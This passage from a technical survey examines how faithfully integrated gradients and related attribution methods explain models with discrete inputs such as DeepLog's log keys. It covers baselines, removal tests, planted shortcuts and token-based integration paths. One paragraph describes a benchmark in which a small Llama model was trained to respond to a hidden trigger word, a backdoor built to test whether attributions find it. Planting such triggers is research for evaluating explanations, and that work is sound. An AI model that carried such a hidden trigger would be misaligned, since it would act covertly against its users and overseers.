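On images, the baseline can matter much more. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 photographs using DiffID, a quality score on which higher is better. IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The two studies used different measures, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But the weak effect in one text model doesn't guarantee that a log detector will be equally insensitive to the baseline.

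*Beyond Attention* (Nelson, 2026) shows how to build a baseline when an input has more than one part. Its network distinguishes people with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people using the abundances of 1,662 species of gut microbe. Each input vector is a sum $S + A$, where $S$ identifies the species and $A$ encodes its abundance. An all-zero baseline would erase both. Nelson instead keeps $S$ and replaces $A$ with $A_0$, the vector the network has learned for zero abundance. The input then differs from the baseline by $A - A_0$, so a species that is absent from a sample gets an attribution of exactly zero. $S$ also gets an attribution of zero because it is the same in the baseline and the input, although it still affects the gradients along the path.

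In preliminary runs, the IG scores came much closer to summing to the right total with this baseline than with the all-zero vector at the same number of steps. Nelson leaves a systematic comparison for later. A smaller numerical error suggests the output changes less erratically along the path, but it doesn't show the scores are more faithful.

The method carries over directly to log detectors that use message counts, where zero means that an event didn't occur. It applies only partly to sequences of keys. If a Transformer adds a key vector to a position vector, we can hold the position fixed and change only the key, so the score doesn't mix the two. But the key vector still needs a baseline, and a key has no natural zero. For both microbe and message counts, zero is a normal value for a single species or event, but a baseline of all zeros is not a normal input, because it represents a sample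 without any microbes or a session without any events.

### The nearest normal input as a baseline

Anomalies allow a more specific comparison. Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, asks which changes would turn an abnormal reading into a normal one. His detector monitors heating, ventilation and power equipment in offices, and outputs 1 for normal readings and 0 for anomalies. His baseline is the training reading closest to the anomaly among those the detector scores as almost certainly normal. He then applies IG along the line between the two.

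This choice of baseline takes into account that equipment can be normal in several ways. A thermostat allows a wide range of temperatures in an empty office and a narrow range in an occupied one. If it fails at night, the useful comparison is with a normal night, not a normal working day. Because the output is near 0 at the anomaly and near 1 at the baseline, the scores sum to nearly 1, and each can be read as a share of the blame. The baseline's values also show a technician what the readings should have been.

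Sipple illustrated the method on artificial data with 16 features and two clusters of normal points. For a point with three abnormal features, those three received most of the blame, and for a normal point the blame was close to zero. The detector then went into use on more than 15,000 devices in 145 buildings, where over 44% of the device-level anomalies led to a call for technical support. That figure supports the detector, but it doesn't measure whether the blame went to the right features.

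Sipple's detector has an advantage on the points between the baseline and the input. He drew example anomalies uniformly from a box slightly larger than the range of the observed readings, and trained the detector to tell them from the real ones. A straight line between two points in the box stays inside it, so training covered the region that the path crosses, though only sparsely in 16 dimensions. Temperatures can also take intermediate values. Sipple used only numerical features and left categorical data and log lines to future work.

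Applying the idea to event keys requires a definition of "nearest". One-hot vectors give a better measure of distance than learned embeddings, which are unsuitable because stretching the embedding space changes distances without changing any prediction. Two one-hot encoded windows that differ at $m$ positions are $\sqrt{2m}$ apart, so the nearest normal window is the one that differs at the fewest positions. HDFS sessions are so repetitive that a close match will often exist.

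DeepLog complicates the choice of baseline because its alarm depends on the next key as well as the window. Explaining why key 9 was unexpected requires a normal baseline window after which key 9 would have been acceptable. If key 9 never occurs in normal sessions, the training data contain no such window, and it may be impossible to remove the alarm by changing the ten input keys.

If a suitable baseline window exists and differs from the input by one key, the IG score for that key is exactly the effect of replacing it. If three keys differ, IG divides the total effect among them using intermediate points that no log contains. Only eight windows combine the two versions of those three keys, so it is easy to run the detector on all of them and see which changes matter.

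## How can the faithfulness of an attribution be tested on discrete inputs?

Running the detector on every combination of a few changed keys explains one alarm, but it doesn't show whether an attribution method gives reliable scores on other alarms. To test the method itself, researchers first have to decide whether its scores should match the model's behavior or a person's judgment.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that justify each answer, distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the model relied on the inputs the explanation picks out. An explanation can be one without the other. For an LSTM that read reports of medical trials, *ERASER* compared gradients with the network's attention weights. The attention weights agreed fairly well with the marked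 passages (0.506 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the gradients hardly agreed (0.016). But removing the words with the most attention affected the prediction no more than removing random words, while removing the words with the largest gradients lowered the predicted probability by 0.046.

An operator who expects an exception to explain an alarm may reject a correct attribution. If DeepLog raised the alarm because a routine key occurred once too often, a faithful method gives that key the high score. The operator's disagreement is useful information about the detector only if we already know that the attribution is faithful.

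### Three scores based on removal

Most faithfulness tests remove the highest-scoring inputs and measure how the output changes. Suppose a detector reads the window 22, 5, 11, 9, 11 and gives key 26 a probability of 0.80 of coming next. An attribution method ranks key 9 highest. Without key 9 the probability is 0.50, and with key 9 alone it is 0.60. (These probabilities are invented.)

| Score | Calculation | Example | Better if |
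|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Original probability minus probability without the top keys | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | High |
| Sufficiency | Original probability minus probability with only the top keys | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | Low |
| Log-odds | Log probability without the top keys minus original log probability | ln 0.50 − ln 0.80 = −0.47 | Low |

The first two definitions come from *ERASER*, which also averages each score over removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a window of ten keys, 1% and 5% are each less than one key. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) calculates the log-odds score by replacing the top 20% of words with zero padding. Despite its name, the score is a difference of log probabilities.

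All three scores were designed for confident predictions. An alarm concerns a key with a low probability, and removing the event responsible should raise that probability. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.02 (again invented numbers), comprehensiveness is only −0.019, while the log-odds score is 3.0. The log-odds score is therefore the better choice for alarms, but a high score is now good.

Removal tests remain standard. For example, *DMDIntel* (2026) compares attribution methods for language models by masking the top tokens with whitespace. Checking that the scores sum to the right total is not a useful alternative because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, any method that satisfies completeness passes automatically.

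### Sequences the model never saw

Deleting a key from a ten-key DeepLog window leaves nine keys, and replacing it with padding or a zero vector produces an input that training probably never included. The output may change because the input is unusual, not because the key was important.

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several LSTMs by hand, with one-hot vectors for the letters a, b, c and d as input. One network detects whether certain pairs of letters occur in order, and stores its progress in its hidden units. Replacing a letter with the zero vector resets these units to zero, their value at the start of a string. The network then loses its record of everything before that letter, so the letter's removal score measures the effect of losing that letter and all the letters before it.

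Using the zero vector also makes the test depend on the origin of the embedding space. The two detectors from earlier give OPEN and ERROR the same alarm scores, but their embeddings are shifted relative to each other. Replacing ERROR with the zero vector lowers the alarm score by 2 in the first detector and raises it by 1 in the second. Gradient × input gives ERROR +2 in the first and −1 in the second, so this removal test would rate both attributions as perfectly faithful.

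Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection more carefully. They argue that, for a given trained model, the replacement did cause the drop, but the size of the drop depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect, such as the random starting weights. For example, if a network learns to classify single words and a test replaces the word with a mask, every score depends on the network's output for the mask, which the training data never determined.

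### Retraining, resampling and softer removal

One remedy is to retrain the model, so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. ROAR, a procedure from Hooker and colleagues, removes the top-ranked features from both the training and test data and measures how much worse a newly trained model performs. But ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations at once, as Hase and colleagues note, so it can't check the explanation of a single alarm. It also tests a different model from the one being explained. HDFS sessions are so repetitive that a retrained detector could probably infer a missing key from the others, which would make a key that the original detector relied on look unimportant.

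Hase and colleagues instead train a single model on both kinds of input. Each batch contains every text twice, once whole and once with a random half or more of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. The removal scores also changed considerably. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points for LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for many randomly masked copies of the input, and from 16.8 to 12.2 for IG. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs heavily influence the scores. However, training on incomplete texts could also teach a network to rely on more words at once, which may explain some of the fall.

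Another remedy is resampling, which fills the gap with plausible tokens and averages the outputs. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways and used the loss of accuracy to measure how unusual the resulting inputs were for the model. Mask tokens and hiding tokens from the attention mechanism worked best. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens, and resampling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. But accuracy is a doubtful measure for resampling, because a plausible replacement can turn a positive review into a negative one, and the model's answer should then change, which counts as an error. Resampling is also easier for event keys than for words, because normal logs show which of the 29 keys occur in a given context.

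*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) also hides tokens from attention, since deleting them would change the positions of the remaining tokens. An LSTM detector such as DeepLog has no attention mechanism, so this method can't be used on it.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose "soft" tests that erase tokens partially instead of removing them whole. For soft comprehensiveness, they set randomly chosen numbers in each token's vector to zero, erasing more of them for tokens with higher attribution scores. They judge a test by how often a real attribution does better on it than random scores for the same text. This happened 52.9% of the time for soft comprehensiveness, against 39.4% for the ordinary version, and 46.2% of the time for soft sufficiency, against 34.9%. Chance would give 50%, though ties count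 as failures, which may partly explain the figures below that. A partly erased vector also doesn't correspond to a real key, and rotating the embedding space changes what gets erased.

A later version of the soft test keeps each whole token with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this version favors methods that give high scores overall. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG kept 18. Soft sufficiency, where higher is better in this version, was 0.132 for random scores and 0.089 for IG. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes all methods keep the same expected share of words.

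After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency in both of the main language models tested. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores still tied with IG in one of the models (both 0.499) and beat gradient × input (0.493). This result alone doesn't show whether the attributions were poor or the test was insensitive.

### Why removal tests favour removal methods

Even with familiar inputs, these tests would favor methods that measure the effect of removals, because the tests themselves consist of removals. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches directly for the explanation with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Even the simplest version of the search beat LIME, the best of the ordinary methods, and ran more than ten times faster. Hase and colleagues used a cruder search that drew random sets of tokens and kept the set with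 the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

A high score therefore shows that a method predicts the effects of removal well, which is useful, but anyone who wants those effects can measure them directly. A ten-key window has only 1,024 subsets, so we can also calculate the best possible score and report how far each method falls short of it. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) goes further and urges researchers to stop trying to improve their results on unreliable evaluations.

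### Planted shortcuts

The planted-token test of Bastings and colleagues starts from a model whose behaviour is partly known. They added artificial examples to text datasets, making them 20% larger, and labelled each one according to a rule about special tokens. They used three rules:

- A single token determines the label.
- The token determines the label only if a second special token is also present.
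- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

For the second and third rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the token alone was not informative.

The models trained on the mixed data learned the rules. They classified at least 99.7% of new artificial examples correctly, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short film-review sentences. The IG rows use logits.

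| Method | LSTM: one token / with context / ordered pair | BERT: one token / with context / ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
| IG, padding baseline | 1.00 / 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 |

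The gradient norm works well for BERT but not for the LSTM, where it typically finds only one of two planted tokens. Gradient × input does well for the LSTM, which is the more relevant result for DeepLog. But it is less reliable on long inputs, and its score for the rule with context fell to 0.35 on full-length film reviews.

LIME's results also support the concern about unfamiliar inputs. With BERT and the rule with context, LIME scored 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token but 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the models encountered unknown-word tokens, but not mask tokens, while learning the task.

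The test avoids judging attributions by removal, but it ignores the sign and size of the scores, and each result comes from a single training run.

The procedure would transfer easily to a next-key detector. We could add a new key to some HDFS sessions, make a particular event always follow it, and train a second DeepLog on the modified data. If the detector learned the rule, the new key should get the highest attribution score whenever the detector predicts that event.

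### Hand-built networks

When a network's weights are set by hand, we know exactly how it works. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs such networks with artificial data so that each pair tests one kind of behaviour. In the categorical interaction unit, a category $c$ (0 or 1) sets the weight that multiplies a number $x$. Suppose the weight is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$. With $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the output is 6.

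The benchmark defines the correct scores by setting $x$ to zero first and then $c$. Setting $x$ to zero reduces the output from 6 to 0, and setting $c$ to zero then changes nothing, so $x$ should get 6 and $c$ should get 0. In the opposite order, $c$ would get 4 and $x$ would get 2. The benchmark's definition always gives the category $c$ a score of zero, even though switching it alone would change the output from 6 to 2.

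IG matched these answers exactly in the hand-built network, while Shapley value sampling, which averages over different orders of removal, had a mean squared error of 0.073. The ranking reversed in another unit, where a category cancels the effect of a number, with an error of 0.175 for IG and 0.055 for Shapley sampling. The benchmark removes the category first in this unit. Lee and colleagues explain that gradient methods gave both features zero, which would have been correct under the order used in the interaction unit. The correct attribution therefore depends partly on the chosen order of removal, even when the mechanism is fully known.

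These categories enter the network as the numbers 0 and 1, so the units don't test the effect of an embedding table. The same benchmark includes a language-model test that does involve one. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give a fixed one-character response whenever a rare trigger word appeared in the prompt. They scored each attribution method on a scale that rises with the share of attribution given to the trigger. Removing one token at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and IG 0.04. Lee and colleagues suggest that IG did badly because its straight path crosses points that represent no token. The gap is too large to ignore, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

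Hao's hand-built LSTMs are closer to DeepLog, and deleting a letter from one of their strings always leaves a valid string, which makes a removal test unusually fair. Two of the networks classify every string identically, but one counts letters while the other moves between stored states. Hao repeatedly deleted the letter with the highest score until none of the relevant pairs remained. The best possible method would delete 42.7% of each string on average. IG deleted 47.5% with the counting network but 94.9% with the other, nearly as much as random deletion (96.1%). Gradient × input deleted 65.7% with the counting network and 96.0% with the other.

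### The invariance test

Discrete inputs also allow a test that doesn't require a known correct answer. We rewrite the detector so that its outputs stay the same on every sequence of real keys and then check whether the attributions change.

1. Choose a rewrite that cannot affect real sequences. One option is a shift or an invertible linear map of the embedding table that the next layer undoes. Another is a bend between keys, like the term $6x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ from the earlier example, with one-hot entries at two different positions as $x_1$ and $x_2$.
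2. Run both versions on real windows and confirm that the outputs agree up to rounding error.
3. Recompute the attributions by the same recipe. A zero baseline stays at zero, while a baseline of real keys takes their new vectors.
4. Compare the signs, rankings and sizes of the scores.

The bend is the most demanding of the three rewrites. In the earlier example, it turned $f = x_1x_2$, an alarm that requires both an exception and an interruption, into $h$. Replacing the exception with a routine event lowers both $f$ and $h$ by 1. The slope with respect to $x_1$ at the real window is 1 for $f$ but $1 - 6 = -5$ for $h$, so the first-order estimate for $h$ is a rise of 5.

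| Score | Shift | Linear map | Bend between keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Changes | Same | Changes |
| First-order replacement estimate | Same | Same | Changes |
| IG, zero baseline | Changes | Same | Changes |
| IG, baseline of real keys | Same | Same | Changes if several positions differ |
| Measured replacement effect | Same | Same | Same |

If a score changes, it depends partly on how the detector treats inputs that no log can produce, and at least one of the two versions must be wrong as an account of the detector's discrete behaviour. This doesn't show how large the problem is in an ordinary trained detector, because we can make a shift or bend as large as we like. Shifting the table just enough to put the mean embedding at zero is more informative. If that modest change reverses the signs of many scores, an operator shouldn't rely on them.

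Failing the test can rule a method out, but passing it is weaker evidence, because a method that scores each key by its position in the window passes every version of the test without explaining anything. A method that passes still needs checking against real replacements or planted shortcuts.

A change in a network's internal workings can be a reason for a faithful attribution to change. This applies to some extent to Hao's two networks, which reach the same answers by different routes and may also differ in their logits. It hardly applies to a shift of the embedding table, which leaves every value after the first layer's bias unchanged.

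## Do integration paths built for tokens solve the problem?

When several keys differ from the baseline, integrated gradients (IG) divides the total effect using vectors that no log can produce. Researchers who work on text have tried to fix this by changing the path from the baseline to the input. Some keep the path close to real words, some change one word at a time, and some use a curved path. The total effect depends only on the path's endpoints, so a new path can only change how IG divides that total among the words.

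Evidence from current language models supports the complaint about the straight path. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) studied a prompt in which "Columbia" is the main reason Llama 3.2 predicts the word "liberal". They plotted the gradients along the line from an all-zero input to this prompt. At about 1% of the full input, the gradients were large and fell overwhelmingly on the earliest tokens, because these models tend to direct attention to the start of a text. Halfway along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The points near zero dominated the sum, and the IG scores obscured the influence of "Columbia".

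They also ran a removal test on six models and two datasets. IG did clearly worse than gradient × input in six of the twelve comparisons, practically tied in five and did better in one. The test replaced tokens with zero vectors, so it also gave the models unfamiliar inputs.

### A path past neighbouring words

Sanyal and Ren proposed Discretized IG, which replaces the line with points close to real words. It builds the path backwards, from the word to the baseline (the padding token), and repeats two operations:

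1. Anchor search: look up the current word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table and choose one as the anchor.
2. Monotonic adjustment: keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the current word's coordinate and the baseline's. Replace every other coordinate with the current word's, moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of points.

The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path, and the unadjusted anchor becomes the current word for the next round. If $v^1, v^2, \dots$ are the points in order from the baseline to the word, the score for coordinate $i$ is

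$$\sum_k \frac{\partial F(v^k)}{\partial v_i}\,\big(v_i^{k+1} - v_i^k\big).$$

There are two rules for choosing the anchor. The greedy rule picks the neighbour that the adjustment would move least, while the max-count rule picks the one with the most coordinates already in range. Suppose the current word is $(4,4,4)$, the baseline is zero and $m = 4$, so any coordinate out of range becomes 3. Given the neighbours $(3,2,9)$ and $(3,5,5)$, the max-count rule picks the first, which has two coordinates in range but would move 6 units, to $(3,2,3)$. The greedy rule picks the second, which has one coordinate in range but would move 2.8 units, to $(3,3,3)$.

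Neither adjusted vector belongs to a word, so the second operation partly undoes the first. Sanyal and Ren measure the remaining distance with the word-approximation error, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest word. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the SST2 film reviews, the error was 0.344 on the straight path and 0.227 with max-count. They acknowledge that the error is still not close to zero.

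Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients*, adjust the anchors because they believe the sum can approximate an integral only if every coordinate moves in one direction. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that path integrals don't require this. Without the adjustment, every point could be a real word, so the word-approximation error would be zero.

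Stopping only at real words wouldn't solve the problem. If the path goes from word $a$ to word $b$, the corresponding term is the gradient at $a$ multiplied by $e_b - e_a$. This is the first-order estimate of the effect of replacing $a$ with $b$, so it has an error from curvature. Adding points between $a$ and $b$ would shrink the error, but those points aren't words. For a nonlinear model, then, a path that stops only at real words generally doesn't satisfy completeness.

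Sanyal and Ren's results show a mild version of this trade-off. Three rounds of inserting midpoints cut the gap between the sum of the attributions and the true difference in outputs from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the log-odds score, where lower is better, worsened from −1.259 to −1.181. The average distance to the nearest word hardly changed, so something other than distance may explain the worse log-odds.

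### The baseline mattered more than the path

Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three sets of film reviews (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), using removal scores for the top 20% of words. Discretized IG had the best log-odds score in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The table shows one of those eight and the exception.

| Model and data | Measure | IG | Greedy | Max-count |
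|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | Log-odds (lower is better) | −0.950 | −1.222 | −1.259 |
| | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.248 | 0.310 | 0.307 |
| | Word-approximation error | 0.344 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | Log-odds | −0.733 | −0.683 | −0.470 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.121 |
| | Word-approximation error | 0.708 | 0.484 | 0.470 |

For RoBERTa on IMDB, the path came closer to real words but the scores got worse. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between log-odds and word-approximation error ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 and averaged 0.32. With DistilBERT, anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, without a search for good neighbours, achieved about 90% of the improvement in log-odds on IMDB and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. On BERT, gradient × input, which has no path, had better sufficiency than Discretized IG on all three datasets.

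Enguehard then repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline instead of padding. These are the comprehensiveness scores on SST2, including those of sequential IG, the method that Enguehard proposes:

| Method | DistilBERT: padding / mask | RoBERTa: padding / mask | BERT: padding / mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.251 / 0.445 | 0.227 / 0.405 | 0.235 / 0.345 |
| Discretized IG | 0.310 / 0.384 | 0.249 / 0.263 | 0.292 / 0.287 |
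| Sequential IG | 0.466 / 0.473 | 0.398 / 0.440 | 0.393 / 0.392 |

With the mask, ordinary IG beat Discretized IG on log-odds and comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. (Log-odds scores from the two baselines aren't comparable with each other. The score for gradient × input, which has no baseline, also changed, from −0.454 to −0.263 for BERT on SST2, so the test itself probably replaced words with padding in one case and masks in the other.)

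The experiment shows that much of Discretized IG's original advantage came from comparing it with a poor baseline. Enguehard concludes that the result seems to undermine the idea that the discreteness of the embedding space matters. That goes too far, because the straight line from the mask also runs through vectors that belong to no word, and the experiment doesn't show that they are harmless. Aghababaei and colleagues found the mask slightly worse than padding for a different RoBERTa model, so its benefit isn't universal.

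A later variant has the same issue. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) argues that Discretized IG's points can be unevenly spaced and stray far from both ends of the path. Its method first places equally spaced points on the straight line from the mask to the word. For each point, it finds the nearest real words, chooses an anchor by the greedy or max-count rule, and applies the monotonic adjustment.

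On SST2 with DistilBERT, the reported comprehensiveness is 0.389 for the uniform path, 0.301 for Discretized IG and 0.248 for IG. But the IG figures for SST2 are identical to those of Sanyal and Ren, who used the padding baseline, so the comparison changes both the baseline and the path. In Enguehard's separate experiments, plain IG from the mask scored 0.445 on the same measure. Although the two sets of experiments were run separately, nothing here suggests that the uniform path improves on a straight path from the same baseline. On a question-answering dataset, with the top half of the tokens masked, the uniform path scored only slightly higher than IG (0.742 against 0.732 for the start of the answer).

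Their method also falls well short of completeness. The median gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference was 15% to 31%, depending on the model and dataset. For Discretized IG, they measured gaps of 30% to 110%, including 33% for DistilBERT on SST2, where Sanyal and Ren had reported 4.9%. Discretized IG is evidently sensitive to implementation details.

### Nearest neighbours among 29 keys

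Looking for a nearby word makes some sense in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, where "good" has neighbours such as "great" and "nice". HDFS has only 29 keys, so the nearest neighbour of a routine event may be far away, or it may be an exception event. In a table built from template text, "terminating" and "Interrupted" are probably neighbours, so a path from one could pass close to the other.

Both discretized methods also depend on the embedding table in ways that IG does not. Stretching the table changes which keys are nearest, and rotating it changes which keys have coordinates between those of two others. Applying an invertible linear map to the embeddings and undoing it in the next layer leaves IG's scores unchanged but generally changes those of the discretized methods.

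By a rough calculation, the adjustment may overwrite most of the anchor. If the coordinates of three vectors were independent draws from the same distribution, any one vector's coordinate would lie between those of the other two a third of the time. With 32 numbers per key, the adjustment would keep about 11 of the anchor's coordinates and overwrite the other 21.

Discretized IG fails with DeepLog's original one-hot vectors. All keys are the same distance apart, so none has a nearest neighbour. Suppose the current key is 4, the baseline is the zero vector and the search chooses key 10 as the anchor. In place 4, the anchor's 0 is within the range from the baseline's 0 to the current key's 1, so it stays. In place 10, the anchor has a 1, but the current key and the baseline both have 0, so the adjustment changes the 1 to 0. The result is the zero vector, and so is the result of every later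 round.

The path therefore goes from the key to zero in one step, at all ten positions at once. Sanyal and Ren's sum takes the gradient at the end of each step that is closer to the baseline, which here is the all-zero window. Unless we add midpoints, the score for key 4 is the detector's gradient at an input with no events, and the other nine keys in the window don't affect it. The path's intermediate points are on average 1 away from the nearest real key, compared with about 0.5 for the straight line that the method was supposed to improve.

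### Moving one key at a time

Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, addresses a different problem. Ordinary IG moves all the words together, so the partly moved words may form a sentence that means something else. Sequential IG avoids this by moving one word at a time.

Let $v$ be the real window, and let $\bar v^{(t)}$ be the same window with a baseline vector $b$ at position $t$. Nothing moves between them except position $t$, so completeness gives

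$$\sum_i \mathrm{SIG}_{t,i} = F(v) - F(\bar v^{(t)}) .$$

Two runs of the detector are therefore enough to compute the same score. If $b$ is the vector of a real key, the score is the replacement effect with its sign reversed. If $b$ is the mask, the score is the effect of masking one event.

Enguehard states this equality as a form of completeness for each word but still computes the integral. He calls running time an important drawback and reports that scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews took around five days for BERT and RoBERTa. An average SST2 sentence has about 25 words, so 50 steps per word require 1,250 gradient evaluations, while calculating the scores directly would take 26 forward passes. A DeepLog window would require 500 gradient evaluations or 11 forward passes. Approximating the integral can also make the scores worse, an error that direct calculation avoids. When Enguehard used ten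 steps instead of 50 for BERT on SST2, comprehensiveness fell from 0.392 to 0.373.

The paper then divides the scores by the norm of the attributions. The divisor is the same for every word in a sentence, so this keeps the scores' signs and order but removes their units. If the norm is taken over the word scores, two keys with effects of 0.3 and −0.4 get scores of 0.6 and −0.8, and so do two keys with effects of 0.003 and −0.004. Someone reading a log alarm would want to know whether the effects were large or small, so it is better to leave out the normalisation.

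The equality also shows that sequential IG preserves symmetry in an example from Enguehard's appendix, which claims the opposite. In the example, the model satisfies $F(x_1, x_2) = F(x_2, x_1)$ and the input is the same word $x$ twice. Masking the first word gives $F(b, x)$, and masking the second gives $F(x, b)$. These are equal by assumption, so both words get the same score.

However, scores for different keys don't generally add up to the total. If an alarm needs both an exception and an interruption, replacing either one with a routine event stops it, so each scores 1 and the sum is 2 rather than 1. The earlier functions $f$, $g$ and $h$ all give these scores, although ordinary IG gave the exception ½, ⅓ and −½ respectively. With a real key as the baseline, sequential IG passes the invariance test that ordinary IG fails, because the functions' behaviour between keys cancels out.

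In Enguehard's tests with the mask, sequential IG had better comprehensiveness than IG in seven of nine combinations. This is weak evidence that sequential IG is more faithful, because comprehensiveness is tested by removing words and sequential IG measures the effect of removing a word. Aghababaei and colleagues found that it improved on IG only in comprehensiveness, and only on texts of up to about ten tokens, which is also about the length of a DeepLog window. The top 20% of such a text is only two words, so the effects of removing each word separately probably predict the effect of removing both well.

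### Curved paths and the shape of the embedding space

Another approach is to bend the path so that it stays where the model's gradients are well behaved or the inputs resemble real data. *FRInGe* (2026) proposes such a path for image classifiers and describes several earlier ones. Guided IG first changes the features with small derivatives, to avoid regions where the gradient is erratic. Geodesic IG, from *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, measures distance using the model's derivatives and looks for the shortest path, for example through a graph of neighbouring data points. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher et al., 2024) uses a generative model to learn a curved surface on which natural images lie, and integrates along that surface.

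For event keys, these ideas have the same problem they were meant to avoid. A distance based on the model's derivatives between keys depends on behaviour that training never constrained, so terms like the one in $h$ would change the path as well as the gradients along it. Learning a surface from data would require data between the keys, which don't exist.

Language models have far more tokens, but it is doubtful that even their embeddings lie on a smooth surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) examines the embedding tables of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. On a smooth surface of dimension $d$, the number of tokens within a small radius $r$ of a given token should grow roughly as $r^d$, so the slope of a plot of log count against log radius estimates the dimension. A significant change in slope is evidence against a smooth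 surface around that token.

They found such changes at between 33 and 68 tokens per model, or about one token in a thousand. The test can only reject a smooth surface, so it doesn't show that the other tokens lie on one. The estimated dimension also varied widely within each table. At small radii in Mistral 7B, the middle half of the estimates ran from 9 to 220, whereas a single surface would have one dimension throughout. Earlier work that they cite found tokens with no close neighbours. They conclude that distances along a supposed surface may be unrelated to meaning. They acknowledge that a sharply curved surface could still fit the data, but distances along it would be numerically unstable. For a log detector, infinitely many smooth surfaces pass through 29 points, and the logs provide no basis for choosing among them.

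The shape of a path between embeddings can affect a model's behaviour, though. Diffusion language models generate text by gradually filling in masked positions, and *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives them mixtures of the mask vector and the vectors of candidate words. Mixtures taken from an arc gave higher accuracy than mixtures from a straight line rescaled to the same length in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether an arc would give more faithful attributions.

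Recent attribution methods for models trained on masks still integrate along a straight line. Madsen and colleagues use the line from the mask's embedding to the word's. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) uses a line inside the network, from a layer's activations when the prompt is masked to its activations when the prompt is present, and repeats this at many layers and stages of generation. Both endpoints come from the kinds of input used in training, but the blends of activations between them need not correspond to any text. The paper recommends the method as a low-compute first check before experiments that intervene on the network, which is a reasonable use.

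*Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues) avoids interpolating word vectors by integrating over the model's attention scores, starting from random baselines. DeepLog's LSTM has no attention scores, so the method can't be used there.

### A path through probabilities

A path can also avoid fractions of a key by continuously changing the probabilities of feature values instead of the values themselves. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) starts with every feature drawn at random from its values in the training data. It then gradually concentrates each distribution on the value that occurred, and divides the change in the model's average output among the features. For tabular data, the model receives only feature values that occur in the training set. The method needs the model's outputs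 but not its gradients, so it also works for decision trees.

In a two-dimensional test, Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in a function around while explaining the output at a fixed point far from the bump. IG's scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. The new method's scores also changed, but less. Their experiments used images and numerical tables. They mention that the method could handle categorical features by checking whether two values are equal, but they did not try it.

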